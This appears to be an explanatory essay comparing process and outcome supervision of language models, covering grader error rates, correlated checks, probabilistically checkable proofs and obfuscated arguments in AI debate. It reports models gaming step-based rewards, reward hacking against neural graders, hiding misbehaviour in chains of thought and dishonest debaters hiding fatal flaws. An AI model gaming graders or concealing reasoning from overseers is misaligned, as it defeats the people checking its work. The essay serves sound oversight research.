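# Is a single reasoning step easier to check than a final answer?

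## The claim that single steps are easier to check, and the objection it answers

Process supervision is a method of training language models to reason. A grader, who may be a person or another model, gives a verdict on each step of a written solution, and those verdicts become the reward. Under outcome supervision the reward depends only on the result at the end. A short piece of algebra shows the difference. The task is to find every x for which (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4, and someone writes:

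1. The two brackets multiply to 4, so x + 3 = 4 or 2 − x = 4.
2. If x + 3 = 4, then x = 1.
3. If 2 − x = 4, then x = −2.

Final answer: x = 1 or x = −2.

The answer is right because both values satisfy the equation and a quadratic has at most two roots. However, line 1 assumes that if two numbers multiply to 4, one of them must be 4, which is false because 8 and ½ also multiply to 4. With 6 on the right-hand side, the same method gives 3 and −4, but the correct solutions are 0 and −1.

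Outcome supervision gives this solution full reward. Process supervision with a competent grader rejects line 1 and accepts lines 2 and 3, since each of those follows from the assumption it starts with. (A step, here and below, is any unit of a solution that can get its own verdict: a line, a paragraph, a lemma with its proof.)

Language models write solutions like this too. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print one from a model trained on final answers alone. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly gets six a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and still arrives at the correct answer, 12. The researchers deliberately chose an especially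 bad case, but such errors were not rare. In the best earlier system they cite, 14.0% of the solutions with a right answer had at least one wrong step, and their own best method cut that share to 3.4%.

### The Goodhart objection and the reply

The standard objection to grading steps is that it ignores what training does to any measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* gives the popular version of his law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In process supervision, the measure is the grader's verdict. The grader accepts valid steps, but it also accepts any invalid step it fails to catch. If those invalid steps are easier to produce, training makes them more common, even if nobody intends it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)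 warns of this result, in which a model sounds correct while it becomes less reliable.

A forum essay of July 2023, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, questions the distinction between process-based and outcome supervision. It argues that each printed step is the outcome of a computation that nobody sees, so rewarding printed steps is outcome supervision with smaller outcomes, and calling it "process-based" is "almost a shell game". According to the essay, such training does favour steps that look better to people than they are, but careful audits should keep the effect small, and this failure is much milder than a model manipulating its auditors into helping it escape.

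The objection is strongest when the correct answer is already known. A program comparing −2 with −2 gets the same result however confident the prose is, but that confidence may well convince a person or a model reading line 1. Rewarding steps instead of answers then replaces a check that writing style cannot affect with one that it can. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a similar argument in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model of that name. DeepSeek checked answers by fixed rules and refused to use neural reward models on reasoning tasks, whether to score answers or steps, because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which a system collects high reward for behaviour its designers do not want. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's further reasons for abandoning step rewards, including that it is hard to define a step in general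 reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The second of these directly contradicts the claim that single steps are easier to check.

Models can also exploit step rewards when every step is judged correctly. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many trivial steps, which raised the share of correct ones, and models that, under a different formula, put a whole solution into a single step. The weakness lay in how the reward counted steps, so a perfect grader would not have removed it.

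Defenders of process supervision can agree that the pressure to exploit the grader moves from answers to steps, but reply that a grader judges one small step more reliably than a whole result, so there is less to exploit. Ought and OpenAI, which made the two best-known public cases for process supervision, each support part of this reply and assume the rest.

In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun published the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They were members of Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant. They define a process-based system as one built on a division of the task that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. They claim two advantages for it. First, on tasks such as forecasting over decades, outcomes come too late to learn from, so judging the reasoning is the only option. Second, a system that isn't optimised for an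 outcome measure has no incentive to game one, which they call "safety by construction". Their model is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers had confidence in because its plan and modules were well understood.

Both advantages follow almost directly from the definition, and neither concerns how often a grader is wrong. If nobody rewards outcomes, nobody games the outcome measure, but the step measures used instead could still be gamed. The claim that steps are easier to check needs a further assumption, which Ought states openly, that people can reduce long tasks to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks". The essay calls this the fundamental problem to solve, so it is still a research goal, not a result. The reduction is easy in the algebra above, but much less clear in Ought's own example, a literature review on whether iron supplements would help someone. One step there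 is to decide whether a study's risk of bias is acceptable, and judging that well could require reading most of the study and knowing something about the field.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) supports its argument with an experiment in which a process reward model, trained to score each step, picked out correct solutions to competition-style problems more reliably than a reward model trained on final answers. OpenAI also claimed a benefit for alignment, since process supervision rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse. This assumes that the reasoning people endorse is sound, and the Goodhart objection is that training makes this less true. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) explain in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that they did not train the model that wrote the solutions against the reward model, so the experiment provides little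 evidence about this objection. OpenAI added that it did not know how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

OpenAI has since become warier of rewarding how reasoning reads, at least for the chain of thought, the working text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Its policy is now not to grade chains of thought directly when training these models, because a model rewarded for clean-looking thoughts may leave out the ones that reveal misbehavior. This is the Goodhart objection again, although a chain of thought is not quite a written proof. In some training runs, OpenAI's graders had access to the chains of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that this did no damage, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

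Uesato and colleagues come closest to stating the reply directly. They trained a reward model only on whether each solution's final answer was right, yet its predictions agreed more often with human labels on the steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect the reason is that recognising a correct step is simpler for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing. They caution that the result may depend on school mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

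Another defence of step rewards does not depend on steps being easier to judge. If a rating of each action determines the reward for that action alone, then an action that corrupts later ratings gains no reward from doing so. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used this idea in a training method at Google DeepMind. An overseer scores each action for how useful it looks for the future, and training maximises only that immediate score. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of all the rewards, even when every step gets one, so it can still favour a scheme spread over several steps, such as writing trivial tests first and then code that passes them. Their method removes the incentive for such schemes, but not for a single bad action that the overseer rates highly. The paper describes that remaining problem as easier to address, but solving it still depends on how well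 someone can judge one step.

Ivan Vendrov, commenting under Ought's essay, doubted that the advantage holds as systems get larger. He thought he could probably predict the behaviour and failure modes of a machine learning system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment much better than those of an equally capable program of thousands of lines written by people. Either might fail on inputs chosen by an adversary, but he argued that engineers can more easily generate such inputs automatically for the learned system and guard against them. He suggested that scarce human supervision might therefore be better used to specify the outcome. Vendrov offers no measurements, and his comparison with software is not entirely fair to proofs. A proof's conclusion holds if every step really follows from what came before, but a program can do the wrong thing even when every line is sensible.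 Most of the tasks Ought cares about, such as policy and long-range planning, seem closer to the program. Vendrov is still right to consider how much each approach achieves with a given amount of human attention.

### Easier than what?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a step with three different things: a final answer with an answer key (a known correct result), a final answer without one, and the whole solution, with all the steps and the answer judged together.

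When a final answer can be compared with a key, checking it usually takes less work than checking a step. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a program finds the number after a fixed marker in the solution and tests whether it lies within one millionth of the correct value. Steps have no such key, so someone has to read them. Lightman and colleagues could label answers automatically but hired people to label steps, and their training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Uesato and colleagues compared two methods with similar final-answer error rates and found that one needed between one and four tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of supervision per question, while the other, which imitated full worked solutions, needed hundreds. They also discarded about a fifth of their step annotations because annotators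 disagreed too much or had flagged the problem as ambiguous.

Programs can check some narrow properties of steps with little compute. One test in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training* checks whether the stated value of a named quantity changes between non-adjacent steps. It would miss the false rule in line 1 because no value changes there.

Comparing an answer with the key is easy, but a match does not show that the reasoning was valid, as both the algebra and the face masks illustrate, and a mismatch does not show where the reasoning first went wrong. Shao, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out that theorem proving requires a rigorous derivation and often has no numerical result, so rewards for final answers do not apply. The question usually includes the conclusion to be proved, so every attempt ends with it, whether or not the proof is valid.

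Without an answer key, whether a step is easier to check than the final answer depends heavily on the problem. Anyone can test x = −2 in seconds by substituting it into the equation, without seeing the reasoning, though this does not establish that there are no other solutions. To check the number of face masks, the grader has to do the sum again. There may be no way yet to test a forecast about the next thirty years. A step is most likely to be easier to check in cases like these last two, where the grader can judge almost nothing from the answer alone.

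Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answers to help them resolve their own misunderstandings, and Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a full reference solution. These labels therefore do not show how well people judge steps when nobody knows the answer, which is the situation Ought had in mind.

Accepting one step also tells a reader very little about whether the answer is right. To accept the result on the strength of the reasoning, a reader has to judge every step it depends on, and the alternative is then to judge the whole solution. The two tasks may take nearly the same work. Lightman and colleagues note that, without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. A careful reader of the whole solution already goes through the steps in order. That reader also sees the later steps, which sometimes matter.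 *OPV* (2025) instructs model graders to consider the entire solution because a step can look wrong until a later one corrects it, for example by discarding an extraneous root.

### Four meanings of "easier"

Even with the comparison fixed, "a step is easier to check" can mean at least four things:

- the grader needs less time for each verdict;
- the grader makes fewer errors per verdict;
- for the same total effort, the combined step verdicts give fewer errors about the whole solution;
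- the verdicts stay accurate when a model trains to please the grader.

Checking one step almost certainly takes less time than checking a whole solution, because a step is shorter, but checking every step may not take less time in total. The claim that graders make fewer errors per verdict when they judge single steps is empirical, and even if it is true, those errors can add up over a long solution. A grader that wrongly rejects one correct step in fifty will, on average, wrongly reject one step of a correct fifty-step proof. A low error rate also doesn't show whether the grader rarely rejects correct steps or rarely accepts faulty ones. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) therefore measures separately how often a model grader accepts every step of a correct solution and how often it finds the faulty step in an incorrect one. A grader that accepts everything would get a perfect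 score on the first measure without ever finding a faulty step.

The reply to the Goodhart objection depends on the other two. Suppose a mathematician has an hour to check a thirty-step proof. She can read it through and give one verdict, or spend two minutes on each step in isolation and accept the proof only if all thirty pass. If the step verdicts are each more accurate than the single verdict, but combining them gives the wrong answer about the proof more often, then dividing the work has made the reward worse. Most rewards and filters depend on which solutions are accepted, so a developer should want to know how accurately each method judges whole solutions for the same effort.

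The grader must also stay accurate when a model is trained against it, and ordinary accuracy figures do not establish that. Suppose that a grader catches 99 of every 100 wrong steps in a model's present output. That figure depends on the mix of mistakes the model makes now. Training against the grader changes the mix, because the model loses reward for the mistakes the grader catches but not for the ones it misses. After enough training, the wrong steps that remain may be mostly ones the grader misses, and the 99% figure would no longer apply. For the reply to succeed, wrong steps that fool the grader must be rarer, or harder for training to find, than wrong whole results that fool it. Ought's essay does not try to measure this, and OpenAI's experiment was not set up to, because its generator was fixed.

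The reply is open to three counterarguments at these points. First, the grader may not see the information needed to judge a step. For example, dividing both sides by x is valid if x is nonzero, but that condition may appear only in the problem statement and not in the step itself. Second, graders make mistakes even on steps they can see in full, and a long solution has many steps where a mistake could make the overall verdict wrong. Third, a model or a person may build an argument for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is right and nobody can find the wrong one with reasonable effort.

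## Theory: how judgments of single steps combine into a verdict on the whole

### Why local checking can work

Local checking means judging a step using only the step and its stated premises, taking earlier results as given. In a formal proof, checking every step this way settles whether the whole proof is valid. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes such a proof as a list of assertions ending in the theorem, each with an explanation of how it follows from earlier assertions or from the axioms. The logical system fixes the allowed rules in advance. To check a line said to follow from lines 3 and 7, a reader needs only those three lines and the rule.

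If every line of a proof is correct, the conclusion follows from the axioms, because each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines. A proof of a false statement must therefore contain at least one wrong line. It may contain only one, which causes most of the difficulty in checking step by step.

Long addition works similarly. To check one column, a grader needs the two digits, the carry coming in, the digit written underneath and the carry going out. A sum of two 1,000-digit numbers is right exactly when every column is right. Suppose the writer leaves out the carries. In a column with a 4 and a 5, the digit underneath should be 9 if no carry comes in and 0 if one does, and whether one comes in may depend on every column to the right. The missing carry is a simple case of hidden context, meaning information that determines whether a step is valid but that the grader doesn't see.

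In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found results that extend this idea from addition to any computation. Their theorem uses a simple model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. A table can record the whole computation, with one row per step showing the tape, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. The head moves at most one cell per step, so each cell depends only on its immediate neighbourhood in the row above, and a window two rows high and three cells wide is big enough to show any illegal move. The table records a valid, successful computation exactly when the top row is the correct starting position, every window is legal and the machine reaches its accepting state. A longer computation has more windows to check, all of the same size.

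These results show that local checking can work in principle, but they assume a complete record and a checker that makes no mistakes. Ordinary mathematical writing leaves out premises that the author expects the reader to remember. A writer can restore them by dividing a proof into modules and stating what each one assumes, which may keep the context for each check short even when the proof is long. The checker could still make mistakes even if every premise were stated.

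### The weakest-link rule

The natural way to combine step verdicts is the weakest-link rule, which accepts a solution only if the grader accepts every step. Let a be the grader's false-alarm rate (the share of correct steps it rejects) and b its miss rate (the share of wrong steps it accepts). Suppose the solution has n steps, m of which are wrong, and assume for now that the grader's errors on different steps are independent.

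A valid solution passes only if the grader accepts all n correct steps. It accepts each with probability 1 − a, so the solution passes with probability

(1 − a)ⁿ.

A flawed solution passes only if the grader misses all m wrong steps and also accepts the n − m correct ones, which has probability

bᵐ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

For illustration, a grader might reject 2% of correct steps and accept 20% of wrong ones, though real graders vary a lot. A valid twenty-step solution then passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the grader rejects about a third of valid solutions even though it accepts 98% of correct steps. A twenty-step solution with one wrong step passes with probability 0.2 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 14%.

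To pass 95% of valid twenty-step solutions, the grader can wrongly reject at most about 0.26% of correct steps, or roughly one in 390. For hundred-step solutions, the limit is about 0.05%. A grader that accepts 99.9% of correct steps passes a correct sixty-step proof only about 94% of the time.

The 14% is lower than the 20% miss rate only because of false alarms. In about 6% of flawed solutions, the grader misses the real mistake but objects to a correct step, so the solution is rejected anyway. This is the right result for filtering solutions, but in process supervision it involves two errors, since the wrong step earns reward and a correct step loses it.

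False alarms do much less to reduce the reliability of the solutions that pass. According to Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026), if the grader's errors are independent of how the answer arose, a passed check multiplies the odds of correctness by the true-acceptance rate divided by the false-acceptance rate. For solutions with either no wrong step or exactly one, most of the factors cancel and the ratio is (1 − a)/b, which here is 4.9 for solutions of any length. If half the solutions are valid before checking, about 83% of the accepted ones are valid.

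A developer who generates thousands of solutions and needs only a few good ones may therefore tolerate many false alarms. False alarms matter more in training, where they cause sound reasoning to go unrewarded. They are probably not random, as valid work in an unusual style seems especially likely to trigger them.

If a developer can replace a single rejected step, doing so is better than discarding the whole solution. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a model keeps proposing a step until the grader accepts one, then moves on. If an accepted step is wrong with probability q, a chain of n steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose the model gets each proposed step right 95% of the time. Without checking, 64% of twenty-step chains would contain an error. With the grader above, q is about 1.1% and the figure falls to 19%. A false alarm now adds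 only one more attempt at one step, so long solutions no longer fail just because they contain more steps that the grader might wrongly reject.

### Checking each step three times

Checking each step more than once can reduce grader error. With three independent checks and a majority vote, the grader rejects a correct step only if at least two checks are wrong. The false-alarm rate falls from a = 2% to 3a²(1 − a) + a³, or about 0.12%, and the miss rate falls from 20% to about 10.4%. At these rates, about 98% of valid solutions and 10% of flawed ones pass under the weakest-link rule.

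Another policy is to reject a step if any of the three checks rejects it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses this kind of rule to combine repeated runs of a model grader, calling a proof incorrect if any run finds an error in any step. In the example, the miss rate for a step falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%, but a valid solution now passes only if none of the sixty checks raises a false alarm, which happens about 30% of the time.

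The table also includes a third arrangement, in which the grader checks the whole solution three times, applying the weakest-link rule each time, and accepts the solution if at least two of the checks succeed. The last column assumes that half the solutions are valid and the other half contain exactly one wrong step.

| Method, for twenty steps | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Correct verdicts overall |
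|---|---|---|---|
| One check per step | 67% | 14% | 77% |
| Three checks per step, majority vote on each step | 98% | 10% | 94% |
| Three checks per step, one rejection suffices | 30% | 0.3% | 65% |
| Three full passes, majority vote on the passes | 74% | 5% | 85% |

These are also the targets for a grader that reads the whole solution and gives one verdict. To match a single check per step, that grader could reject a third of valid solutions and accept one flawed solution in seven, which doesn't seem very demanding. Matching the majority vote on each step is much harder, because the grader would have to accept 98% of valid solutions and catch 90% of flawed ones. To match the policy where one rejection suffices, it could reject 70% of valid solutions but could accept only about one flawed solution in 400.

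The first row also takes less effort than the others, with twenty step verdicts instead of sixty, so a fair comparison would let the whole-solution grader read more slowly or more than once. If its errors were independent between readings, a grader that did only as well as the first row in one reading would match the last row with three.

How the grader combines the checks makes a large difference here. Three full passes use the same number of verdicts as a majority vote on each step, but they accept far fewer valid solutions, because one false alarm makes a full pass reject a valid solution, while a vote on that step usually corrects the error. But the full passes also accept fewer flawed solutions, so a developer who cares mostly about false proofs might still prefer them.

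Strict checking also looks better when the model can retry a rejected step. If each step is checked three times and one rejection is enough to reject it, fewer than 1% of the twenty-step chains in the earlier example would contain an error. The model would have to propose only about 12% more steps than if the grader accepted everything. These results depend on the three checks being independent.

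### When the checks make the same mistakes

In the worst case, the three checks always agree, so they all accept the same wrong steps and reject the same correct ones. All the methods in the table then return to 67% and 14%, and the extra forty verdicts don't improve the results.

A mixed case seems more realistic. Suppose the grader always misses 10% of wrong steps and has a one-in-nine chance of missing each of the others, independently on each check. The average miss rate is still 20%, so a test with one check per step would show no difference. But if one rejection in three checks is enough to reject a step, the grader now misses about 10% of wrong steps instead of 0.8%. If rejection takes a majority of the three, it misses 13% instead of 10.4%. In the procedure with retries, the share of chains with an error rises from under 1% to about 11%, because the model keeps proposing steps until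 one passes, and most of the wrong steps that pass are ones the grader always misses.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out this effect for answers that must pass several checks in a row. An error that has passed the earlier checks is more likely than average to be one the grader is bad at catching, so each further check adds less evidence. In one simulated example, half the answers are correct, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same error is 0.3. Of the answers that pass five checks, 95.3% are correct, compared with 99.8% if the checks were independent. The share of wrong answers among those that pass is therefore about twenty times higher than it would be with independent checks, and after ten checks it is about 3,000 times higher. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters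 and do not measure how correlated real graders are.

Repeating checks cannot remove errors that every check accepts. If half the answers are correct and 10% of the wrong ones always pass, at most about 91% of the accepted answers can be correct, however many checks there are. Han also shows that extra checks can lower this percentage if the grader sometimes rejects correct answers. If few correct answers pass almost every check, but more of the wrong ones do, a long series of checks removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. The first check may still help, so a developer who tests only one could easily miss this problem.

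There is some evidence that real errors are correlated in this way. Han cites work by Tsui (2025) on 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, also find that models often make local errors in proofs but reject the same inferences when they see them in isolation. Both findings give some reason to check steps locally, since taking a step out of the argument that produced it may remove some of the correlation, but less reason to ask a model to reread its own work three times. Han advises using a different model family, source of evidence or tool instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

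Correlation between a grader's errors on different steps also changes how often solutions pass. If a grader objects to some writers' notation and not to others', its false alarms cluster in a few solutions, and more valid solutions pass than the formula predicts. For example, if half the solutions have a false-alarm rate of 4% per step and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but about 72% of valid twenty-step solutions pass instead of 67%. Clustered misses are harmful when a solution has several wrong steps. If two wrong steps rest on the same misconception, the grader may miss both together, and the solution may then pass up to five times as often as the formula's b².

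The checks do not have to be independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who checks a claim by questioning a language model and sometimes misreads the answers. The method needs an upper limit on the chance that each check, as the person carries it out, passes a false claim. Each passed check multiplies a running score by one over that limit. If the limit is 20%, the score rises from 1 to 5, then 25, then 125. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 100, the probability of accepting a false claim is at most 1%, however the model adapts its answers.

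That is close to what defenders of process supervision want, because the guarantee holds even against a model trying to deceive the grader. But the limit on the miss rate must hold on every check, whatever the model writes, including answers it gives after it has already deceived the grader. If a kind of error always fools the person, its limit is 100%, and passing that check adds nothing to the score. Because of the Goodhart objection, an average miss rate from ordinary tests can't supply the limit.

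### Spot checks, and proofs that make errors spread

Checking every step of a long solution is expensive, so it is tempting to check only some of them. If the grader chooses k of the n steps at random and exactly one step is wrong, it chooses that step with probability k/n and then catches it with probability 1 − b. The chance of finding the flaw is

(k/n)(1 − b).

Five checks on the twenty-step solution find the flaw 20% of the time. On a thousand-step proof, twenty checks find it 1.6% of the time, and even a perfect grader would have to read half the steps for a 50% chance of finding it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) similarly notes that in random audits of a language model's computations, a stronger check on each chunk does not help if the audit never selects the bad chunk. This is a particular problem for long arguments with a single mistake.

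Spot checks are more useful in training than for certifying one particular proof. The average verdict on a random sample of steps is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average over all steps, so it can serve as a reward if the developer wants to reward that average. Training also lets the grader check many solutions, which makes it more likely to find a mistake than when it spot-checks a single proof. If a model makes one mistake in each of ten solutions, and an independent five-step check of each solution has a 20% chance of finding it, the grader finds at least one mistake with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

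Computer scientists have found a way around this limit for formal proofs. A probabilistically checkable proof is a proof rewritten so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen bits has a good chance of noticing if the theorem is false. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* explains why the ordinary format is not enough. One can turn the claim that a proof exists into a list of n logical conditions, each involving three bits, so that some set of bits meets every condition exactly when the proof exists. A checker who tests one condition at random reads only three bits. But if the claim is false, the bits may violate just one condition, which the checker has only a 1/n chance of finding.

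The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that a proof can be written in a different format so that a checker reads only a constant number of bits and detects a false proof with constant probability, however long the proof is. Håstad later showed that three bits are enough for a chance of detection close to one half. The lecture notes for *CSE 533* point out that the check quickly becomes reliable when repeated. If one check accepts a false proof at most half the time, a hundred independent checks all accept it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

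It is hard to make one error visible almost everywhere in a proof. Copying the wrong line many times would work if the proof's writer cooperated, but Arora notes in *How NP Got a New Definition* that a writer with something to hide could leave out the copies. The actual constructions use ideas similar to error-correcting codes, which add structured redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if part of it is corrupted.

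As a small example of such a code, suppose part of a proof comes down to the two numbers 3 and 5. The author lists 3 + 5x for every x from 0 to 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. If the author cheats by replacing 5 with 6, the table must list 3 + 6x instead. The two tables agree only at x = 0, so one wrong number changes 100 of the 101 entries. The author could alter just a few entries, but then the table would no longer follow a straight line, and the nearest straight line would still be 3 + 5x.

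The checker doesn't have the correct table to compare with, so it also needs a quick test of whether the table represents the right kind of function. Arora describes one for tables of 0s and 1s that should represent a linear function f. The checker picks two random inputs z and u, looks up three entries and tests whether f(z) + f(u) = f(z + u), where 1 + 1 counts as 0. If the table differs from every linear function in at least a fraction δ of its entries, the test rejects with probability at least δ/2. Further tests then check whether the encoded information satisfies the proof's conditions.

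Ordinary prose has no such redundancy. An author can change only line 12 of a written argument to make it wrong, and the later lines may still follow correctly from it. A formal proof in the usual format has the same weakness, but a computer can rewrite it into a redundant form. A prose argument must first be translated into a formal language because, as Arora notes, computers do not understand English. The rewritten proof may also be very long. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* gives an optimistic estimate of n¹⁰⁶ for one early construction, where n is the length of the original, although the length in later constructions grows only slightly faster than n.

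Translating a proof into a formal language would remove most of the need for spot checks, because an ordinary program can then usually check every line. So probabilistically checkable proofs offer little help to a person with an hour to read thirty pages of English. But they show that the formula for spot checks depends on how people write proofs, and that a format in which errors spread would change it completely.

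### Learning from totals and grading the steps

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that learning from outcome feedback is statistically no harder than learning from step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps and under standard assumptions about the data. People had expected a much larger gap, possibly exponential in the number of steps. This result may seem to make it unnecessary to compare checking steps with checking answers.

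Their setting is a sequence of situations and actions. Each action earns a true reward that depends only on that action and the current situation. The learner sees every reward under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then gives these estimates to an algorithm designed for step feedback.

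This is like working out the prices in a shop from receipts that list the items but show only the total. One receipt gives little information, but a thousand with overlapping items may determine the prices well enough to predict the total for a new basket, even if the individual prices of two items that always appear together remain unknown.

The receipts have to cover what the new basket contains. Let π be the strategy whose average total reward we want to predict and H the number of steps. With N recorded sequences, Jia and colleagues bound the error in that prediction, ignoring constants, by

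H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / N).

Here |R| is the number of reward rules under consideration, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often π takes an action in some situation to how often the old data contains that action in that situation. Earlier analyses often needed the old data to cover whole sequences, which can be exponentially harder. This bound can still require a lot of data. If the number of steps doubles and C stays the same, it requires eight times as much data to guarantee the same error.

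The coverage condition is also less helpful for language models than it first appears. Jia and colleagues note that when training treats each token as an action, the situation is the entire text so far. The last situation therefore contains the whole solution, and covering situations is essentially the same as covering complete solutions. In the shop, this would mean that hardly any two receipts had an item in common. The result is more informative where different sequences pass through the same situations, as in some robotics tasks.

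Jia and colleagues also study step rewards that don't require anyone to judge the step. A model finishes the task many times from a given point, and its success rate estimates the expected result from there. The advantage of an action is how much better the expected result is after that action than the model's average from the same point. They prove that rewarding the advantage preserves the best strategy, while rewarding the expected result itself can lead to a worse one. A developer can therefore get process rewards from outcome checks alone, but only if the outcomes can be checked reliably.

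These results all concern learning and assume that the feedback is correct. In the main theorem, the step rewards are the true ones and the totals are their exact sums, so the theorem does not cover a checker who misreads line 1 of an algebra solution or accepts a persuasive false proof. If the totals come from a grader that accepts 14% of flawed solutions, the method will estimate step rewards that fit the grader's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. More data would make that estimate more precise but would not make the grader more accurate.

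The theorem weakens one argument for process supervision, that a model can't learn efficiently from the final result alone which steps were good. Where a reliable answer key exists and the coverage condition holds, step labels may add less than people expected. But Ought was interested in tasks where nobody can check the outcome, and there the learner needs some trustworthy verdict before it can learn at all. Whether steps or whole solutions can be judged more accurately depends on the grader, which the theorem doesn't cover.

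## Wrong arguments in which almost every step is right: theory and human debates

Twenty random checks rarely find the one flaw in a thousand-step proof, because the checker doesn't know where to look. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to show the checker where to look. Two AI systems are trained to argue in front of a human judge, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss. The debaters break a disputed claim into subclaims until they have narrowed the dispute to a small one, and the judge rules on that subclaim alone.

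Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Bob asks how many of them lie below 500,000. Whatever Alice answers, her count must be wrong for at least one of the two halves, and Bob points to that half. She then has to split it in the same way. After about twenty rounds a single number is left. Alice's count for it is wrong, so she loses when the judge checks whether that number is prime.

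Irving and his co-authors hoped that one such path would be good evidence about the whole argument. They proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems far too long for the judge to work through. The proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, and Bob has to know the right count for every range to tell which half contains the lie. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors treat as a question for experiments.

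### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tried debate with human debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question wrongly, so they could follow an argument but didn't already know the answer. In each round the debaters stated claims and objections, and the next round took up one disputed claim. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

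Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters gave evasive answers, the researchers required explicit claims. When every claim was true but the overall impression was false, they let the honest side debate whether the claims supported the answer. They had no remedy for one tactic, in which a dishonest debater made an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Dishonest debaters could often do this, and as far as the researchers could tell, it was possible for every physics question they were studying.

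These are now called obfuscated arguments. The conclusion depends on many steps, one or a few of which are wrong. The honest debater has good independent reasons to reject the conclusion but can't tell from them which step is wrong. The best honest reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Honest arguments in the same debates were also long. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. At the ends of its branches, the largest disagreement was between a claim with a probability of about 100% and an alternative at 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

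They report no success rates because they were redesigning the rules as they went rather than running a controlled trial. A reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, and the answer was "Not systematically". The debates are therefore good evidence that capable people can get stuck this way, but they give little idea of how often it would happen or how long a physicist new to the argument would need to find the flaw.

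### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem by asking whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself.

A calculation can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 cannot be prime, although the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. More refined tests of this kind work quickly on enormous numbers. The honest debater runs one on RSA-2048, reports that the number is composite and gives a proof that the test is reliable.

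The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. If both claims were true, it would have no prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But the dishonest debater chooses X so that each seems equally likely to be false, and anyone who could reliably tell which claim to attack could use that ability to factor the number. Splitting the ranges into more intervals doesn't help, because at most two of them contain a factor and neither debater knows which.

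The dishonest debater can also copy the honest reply and say that some step in the proof about primality tests must be wrong, without knowing which one. The judge then hears the same complaint from both sides.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater might convince the judge that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake would then be much stronger evidence that none exists than failing to find a factor. A judge could also learn to distrust any argument that depends on a search nobody can carry out.

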